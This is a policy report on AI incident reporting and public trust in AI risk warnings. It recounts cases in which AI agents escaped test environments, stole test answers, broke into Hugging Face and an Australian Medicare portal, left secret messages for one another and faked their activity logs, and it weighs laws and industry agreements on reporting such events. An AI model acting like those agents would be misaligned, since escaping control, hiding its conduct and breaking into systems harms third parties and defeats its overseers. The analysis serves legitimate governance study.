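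Epoch AI's review also relied partly on Anthropic's own evidence. Of the four tests that contributed most to the model's lead, one was Anthropic's, using scores the company had published, two were public, and one was the AI Security Institute's. The outside tests alone still give good reason to believe that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, but less reason to believe that it was much better at finding them.

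### From "fear-mongering" to guardrails

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). *Regulatory capture* means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Six months later, when Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview, Sacks said people should "take this seriously" (Fortune, 2026).

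Sacks is a critic of Anthropic and had no wish to make it look honest, so his agreement is better evidence than a supporter's would be. On 17 April, the White House held what it called a "productive and constructive" meeting with Amodei. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House was seeking wider access to Mythos Preview at the time. Officials evidently believed that the model was powerful, but they could still reject Anthropic's views on regulation.

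The dispute resumed in September, when two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with its concerns. The next day, Trump said unnamed "negative forces" were exaggerating concerns about AI, and on 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

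Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down without anyone's permission. KMXT's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling them to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", because they could be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may be right about the motive, but that would make the warning more believable, because a company has little reason to fear such a lawsuit unless it thinks its product could enable an attack.

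Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He meant to criticize their business sense, but people usually find a statement more credible when it harms the speaker. The exception is when a company expects new rules to hurt its rivals more than itself, as Sacks alleged in 2025.

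Altman's support makes that explanation less convincing, though it does not rule it out. OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, has its own evidence about what its models can do, and had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing five months earlier. Altman also said he would delay taking OpenAI public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. But both companies could gain from a slowdown that made it harder for smaller developers to catch up. People who play down the danger also have interests. Jensen Huang, Trump's ally on this question, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold.

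In November, Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). This was a smaller change than it seemed, because the day before the "hoax" post, Trump had said "we can put guardrails", and House Speaker Mike Johnson had accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures", according to WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Later in November, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation.

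Trump gave no reason for the softer tone, so it is unclear whether new evidence persuaded him. AI had also become a problem for his party before the November elections. His most consistent argument has been that slowing down would let China win. That argument is about the consequences of acting on the warning, so even someone who believed everything Amodei wrote could sincerely make it. An agreement that also bound China might do more to change his mind than further proof of danger.

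### Whom does the public trust?

Polls generally find that people trust scientists more than companies and politicians on AI, although their questions differ. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whom people trusted to make decisions about AI. A CBS News poll asked about government policy.

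| Poll | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | University researchers and international bodies came top, and one in five people trusted nobody |
| Washington AI Network, May 2026 | 1,501 | 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", against 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 | About two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI |

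In the Washington AI Network's poll, only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% did not trust them at all. On regulation, 34% chose their own member of Congress over such an executive, 26% chose the executive, and 40% were unsure. The heaviest users of AI preferred the executive by 44% to 34%. Neither the Washington AI Network nor the Future of Life Institute, which published the Bryson Gillette poll, is neutral. AI companies, including Anthropic, helped pay for the gala at which the Network presented its poll, and the Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 69% would most trust AI researchers outside companies or international bodies.

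Americans view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they worry that AI research has dangerous side effects, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. People who are already worried may be especially hard to reach. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 30% of those very concerned about AI's long-term effects trusted nobody for guidance, as did 35% of those who had never used AI.

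People who distrust a company may still believe its warnings. Someone who doubts a car maker's claim that its brakes are safe may well believe its admission that they are not. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), many respondents took seriously Musk's warning that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads, but most did not trust him to manage the risk. Polls on whom people trust to control AI are therefore poor evidence of whose warnings they believe.

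An experiment could test who is believed by giving people the same warning under different names, as Hovland and Weiss did with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. No published experiment of this kind seems to compare an AI company, an academic, a government and a former employee on the dangers of AI, so there is no effect size to report. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people, but it compared extinction with closer harms such as lost jobs, not one messenger with another. A 2025 survey experiment with 2,142 Americans did vary the messenger, but only between a scientist and a journalist, and its subject was AI's effect on the environment.

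The missing experiment would not be expensive. About 400 people per messenger would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two messengers, roughly half the average effect in general research on credibility. Testing four messengers would take 1,600 people, about as many as the Washington AI Network polled. Former employees would be the most interesting messengers to include. Someone like Coxon has seen evidence inside the company and given up a salary, but may also have a grievance or a new career as a critic.

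### Does an independent tester solve the problem?

Organisations such as the AI Security Institute and METR can test models that the public cannot. In the minister's example, suppose a tester confirms 90% of real dangers and 10% of false ones. If it confirmed the company's warning, the chance of danger would rise from 31% to 80%, even though the minister still doubted the company's motives. But if the minister thought there was a 50% chance that the tester was only repeating what the company had told it, the chance of danger would rise to only 44%.

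Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether people believe these particular testers more than companies. Public trust in independent scientists suggests that people might, if they have heard of the testers. The Mythos dispute is a better guide to whom specialists believe. The institute's results influenced that dispute because it had tested the right version of the model and its report included findings that disappointed each side.

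Testers depend on companies for access, and the terms of that access affect what they can find and publish. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 included a notice that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it before publication. METR deserves credit for printing the notice, but readers could not know what the report would have included without that condition. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment in November 2026 created the same problem, although METR still criticised the company's own risk report.

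Funding also affects trust in a source, especially when people learn about it late. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known. Outsiders could doubt the score even if no one had cheated. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. The AI Security Institute avoids the commercial tie because the British government funds it, but that government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

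In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies embed outside evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices, and said Anthropic would do so whether or not others did. Evaluators inside the company could have checked the espionage logs in 2025, which testing from outside could not do. They would be most believable if the company could not choose which findings they published or remove them for publishing findings it disliked.

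## Would today's AI reporting rules and agreements carry a warning in time?

Evaluators inside a company might discover more incidents, but someone would still have to tell the victims, other developers and governments. California and the European Union already require AI developers to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. Six large American companies have a private agreement to share warnings with one another. Governments have announced several other channels, some of which are not in operation.

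### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the largest training projects reach. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
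2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

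| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Beginning of 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same definition | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
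| Recipient | State emergency office | State authorities | The EU's AI Office |
| Duty to share lessons with other developers | None | None evident | None |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it kills someone or badly harms their health, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights or seriously damages property. Guidance from the European Commission adds cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance is not binding. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". These depend on the harm, and a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

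Other American laws fill few of the gaps. According to a September explainer from CNA, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when certain kinds of personal data leak. A model's attack on someone else's server may fall outside all of these rules if it exposes no personal data and doesn't affect a share price.

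A report to California may not reach everyone who needs the warning. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the state's emergency office must review developers' reports and may forward them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. That list does not include the victim, other developers or foreign governments. The office must also write a yearly summary that combines the reports and removes names. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may help lawmakers, but it would come too late for a company that is running the same faulty test.

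### The Hugging Face breach in California

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the rule about deception could have applied.

In July, when little about the breach was public, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked each condition of that rule in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment to steal the answers to the test, which might count as deceiving their developer, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they had done. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception.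 The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

The case for a duty became stronger in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, the investigation found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is much closer to what most people mean by deception than stealing test answers is, but Snow had given the state's view two weeks before the investigation came out.

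Arnold and Llerena object that a company must know how deceptive and how dangerous its model was before it can tell whether the law requires a report, when the purpose of reporting is to find that out. A company that is unsure also has a strong incentive to decide that the conditions for reporting do not apply.

A clear duty to report would not have warned Hugging Face any sooner. OpenAI contacted the company within a day or two of finding clues in its logs, while California's deadline would have fallen in early August. The state would not have learned much either. Its form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and OpenAI voluntarily published far more than that.

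### The EU inquiry

An official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). That means OpenAI told the Commission within about three days of finding the clues.

The AI Office then judged the information insufficient. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the requests as legally binding. The Commission did not name the recipients, but these seem to be the requests it later confirmed sending to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the answers are inadequate,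 the office can evaluate a model itself and eventually order changes or impose fines. So far it has found no breach of the Act, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

OpenAI may not have had to report anything. The breach did not clearly cause any of the harms that make an incident serious, and the relevant duties begin once a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model leaves the test and affects the EU market. It is sensible for a regulator to want this rule, but the courts would have to decide whether the Act contains it, and companies may prefer to argue about it there than to report every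 escape.

OpenAI also filed an EU incident report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked in May. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the hijacking, and neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed it.

### The Medicare portal

None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. Nobody was hurt, the portal seems to have held no patients' records, and the server was outside both the United States and the EU. But suppose a law had required OpenAI to report the incident to Services Australia. OpenAI knew about it by 12 August, 54 days after its agent got in.

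| Deadline | Latest date for the warning | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, as for imminent danger in California | 13 August | 55 |
| 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois | 15 August | 57 |
| 5 days, as in the EU code | 17 August | 59 |
| 15 days, as in California | 27 August | 69 |
| What happened | 10 September | 83 |

Any of these deadlines would have helped, and the strictest is only two weeks shorter than the loosest. Even the strictest would have left the portal exposed for 55 days, because every deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. A company that monitors its tests poorly therefore gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. A law could correct this by requiring developers to check their test records within a fixed period.

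OpenAI has proposed something similar. It opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but after the Hugging Face breach it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule might have brought the Medicare incident to light in June. To warn Services Australia, it would also have to require the developer to notify the affected third party as well as a California state office.

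### What developers tell one another

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. An example is a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.
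- **Threats** are attempts to gain access to a model or to manipulate it, including details of who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

The agreement is in use. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, under legal arrangements meant to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. The Forum did not publish how many warnings members had sent, how fast, or whether some members only received them, so outsiders cannot check for free-riding. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found the details of the agreement's use unclear,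 and the update did little to clarify them.

The three categories also reflect the companies' worries in early 2025. Two of them concern attacks on models. An incident in which a model attacks someone else fits only under capabilities of concern, and only if the developer treats it as evidence of what the model can do. A faulty test environment that lets agents reach the internet is a developer's mistake that others could easily repeat. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. OpenAI's public statement was apparently enough to prompt that search.

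Membership is a bigger limitation. The agreement covers only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It leaves out Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese developers, and the organisations that models broke into, such as Hugging Face and Services Australia. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. That might bring in xAI but would still exclude the victims.

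An AI ISAC could have a wider membership. The Trump administration proposed one in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security and to share information about threats with the companies that run critical infrastructure. It does not seem to have opened. If it had been running and had worked like the banks' centre, Hugging Face could have sent it a description of the unknown agent on 13 July, and the centre could have asked every developer to check its logs that day, five or six days before OpenAI staff found their own clues.

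Such a centre would need better legal protection than cybersecurity firms have now. The existing antitrust exemption is temporary and covers only cyber threat information. A report that a model lied to its testers, or could help someone make a pathogen, may not qualify. Unlike banks, developers also have to worry that if six rivals learned of a dangerous capability and all postponed their next models, a competition authority could suspect them of agreeing to restrict supply.

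In Meserole (2026), *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, the Forum's director asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He opposed creating entirely new channels, arguing that building on existing relationships is faster. He has a point, since trust takes years to develop. But his own organisation is one of the existing channels, and building on it would let the six companies keep deciding who joins.

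### Reporting to Washington

The US government has started to build a national reporting system, though nearly all of it is voluntary. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process, as Hoefer reports. No federal law clearly requires such disclosure. A company that said nothing would risk the administration's anger, and possibly the loss of government contracts, but not a fine.

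The day after Michael got the job, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Their definition of an incident suits the events of 2026 much better than California's does. A *control incident* happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. It counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. An event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident is a near miss. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event falls under ordinary cybersecurity.

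Under this definition, the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins would both be control incidents, and the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted probably would be too. Developers can report incidents and near misses to all three agencies. But cuts at CISA may limit what it can pass on, and the National Security Agency may have its own uses for what it learns.

California could give federal practices of this kind some legal force. SB 53 lets the emergency office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would then violate California law if it failed to meet it. The October practices may not qualify, because developers follow them voluntarily, but a later version might.

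### Warnings between governments

If OpenAI had told the US government about the Medicare portal in August, an American official would have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government. The two countries share intelligence closely, so there was a way to pass on the warning, but no rule for AI incidents required anyone to do so.

Within Europe and North America, the obstacles are partly legal. Some US state laws restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because the federal government is better able to act on a national security risk. The EU may share confidential information with other countries' regulators once it has signed a confidentiality agreement with them. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States seek such an agreement, since the EU's AI Office may soon know things about American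 models that American agencies do not.

Rival governments have less basis for sharing warnings. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The announcement does not specify what either side would report, to whom, or how quickly. As with warnings about terrorism, each side would have to decide whether the other was telling the truth, and a government that admitted losing control of a model would be giving its rival sensitive information. The channel's value would probably depend on earlier exchanges about minor incidents, which would give each side a record to judge the other by.

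The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Australia is planning tighter rules after the Medicare breach, Information Age reported in November. Requiring companies to notify the owner of any Australian system their models enter would be the most direct response to what happened, though Australia would have trouble enforcing this against a foreign company that kept quiet.

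| Channel | Who receives the warning | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 reports | California's emergency office | Operating |
| AI Act reports | EU AI Office | Operating, with a dispute over what it covers |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six companies | Operating, with no figures on use |
| October practices | NIST, the National Security Agency, CISA | Published and voluntary |
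| Super Intelligence Force process | Federal officials | Under design when last reported |
| New York and Illinois reports | State authorities | Start in 2027 |
| Paris Call alerts | Signatories | Promised |
| US–China channel | The two governments | Announced, with no known use |
| AI ISAC | Member companies | Proposed |
| Australian law | Not yet clear | Planned |

### Would GovAI's recommendations close the gaps?

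In September the research institute GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which makes seven recommendations for reporting laws. It recommends that the laws cover near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations, better ways of identifying whose agent did something, rules on which records developers must keep, legal protection for early reports, and checks that developers fix what went wrong and that others learn from it.

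Reports of near misses would have mattered most in 2026. OpenAI's agents were already probing Hugging Face in May, and other agents tried and failed to get into an Australian health institute's data. Neither event would meet California's definition, but a report of either could have prompted someone to check their defences. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses near-miss reporting and voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds.

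The obvious objection to reporting near misses is that there could be too many reports to handle. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000. If near misses were a hundred times as common, that review would have found about 300, roughly as many reports as ASRS, the pilots' scheme, received in four days in March 1996. A regulator could cope with that. But OpenAI was searching billions of runs, and at the same rate, each billion would contain more than two million near misses. Anthropic was reviewing tests of hacking ability, where break-ins are most likely, so the true rate is surely much lower, though nobody knows by how much.

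A law can allow for this uncertainty by setting different reporting rules for different events. If an agent has entered or tried to enter someone else's system, the developer could notify the owner within a day or two. It could report everything else in a periodic summary, with counts and a few typical cases. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for less urgent events, and a simple notice followed by a full report when a company is busy containing the damage. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, but a two-stage report addresses that concern. OpenAI's experience in Australia shows what can happen when a company waits for the analysis. How the reports are sorted also matters, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the choices California still has to make.

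Including tests and internal use would change the EU's rules more than California's. California's SB 53 already applies to models that a company uses only internally, so its main gap is the level of harm required to trigger a report. In the EU, whether a company has to report could depend entirely on whether the model is on the market. Companies often run their most capable models internally first, sometimes with safeguards switched off for testing, so a law limited to released models would miss the period when surprises are most likely.

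An independent investigation would have answered open questions about Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Aviation investigators would not let an airline choose which days they examine. METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They still found a great deal, and OpenAI deserves credit for letting them in. But their remit excluded the most important question for future warnings, which is whether OpenAI could have warned Hugging Face in May.

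GovAI's proposal on attribution is meant to help victims who, like Hugging Face, cannot tell who is attacking them. Developers could, for example, run their tests from registered internet addresses, so that a victim could look up an intruder and phone the right company. This would help more with careless agents than with devious ones, because an agent that takes over a stranger's account, as OpenAI's did, leaves the stranger's name behind. In those cases the developer's own records are the best evidence, which makes the proposal on preserving data more valuable. As the faked logs in the Hugging Face case show, agents must not be able to edit those records. The October federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs.

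### Paying companies to be honest

A reporting law works only if companies would rather comply than risk being caught. Suppose a developer finds an incident that would cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost business if it became known, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it. Reporting the incident would cost $50 million. According to CNA, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so staying silent has an expected cost of 0.2 × ($50 million + $1 million), or about $10 million. With these invented figures, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. The AI Act gives companies a stronger incentive to report because it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion.

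GovAI instead proposes trials of a *safe harbour*, which would reduce the cost of honesty by protecting companies that report early and candidly. In the example, with fines at California's level, reporting would be worthwhile only if this protection removed about four-fifths of the $50 million cost. Much of that cost is lost business, which no law can remove, so a safe harbour would probably work best together with larger fines and a higher chance of discovery. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes liability protection, and suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith.

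A safe harbour should not deprive victims of their right to compensation because the company that harmed them filed a report. ASRS avoids this by waiving only the regulator's penalty, and only for honest mistakes. An equivalent for AI could bar prosecutors and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from the company's records. Companies' lawyers would find this less reassuring than full immunity, because opponents could use the report to work out which records to request.

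Reports could also help attackers. A collection of reports on recent escapes would describe weak test environments, unpatched flaws and methods that worked. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and officials must consider security and trade secrets before forwarding one. These protections reduce the risk of a leak but make it harder to share lessons. Sending different versions to different recipients would help. The owner of a server needs to know the exact flaw, other developers need to know which part of the test environment failed, and the public needs to know that the incident happened.

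GovAI's last recommendation, on follow-up, is furthest from current practice. INPO sends teams to check whether nuclear plants have acted on its reports, but no AI regulator or industry body does anything comparable. California's governor proposed measures on 18 November that would partly meet the recommendation, including wider incident reporting, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature has not yet enacted them.

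Cost to small firms is a weaker objection to reporting rules than to most regulation. Few small firms can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and a short notice costs little to write. Independent investigations and years of preserved logs would cost much more, but a law could require these only of developers above SB 53's existing threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Small organisations are more often the ones receiving warnings. RubyGems, a university library and a wiki had no security team waiting for a message from an AI company, so a developer that wants to warn such an organisation may have to explain the flaw in plain language and help to fix it.
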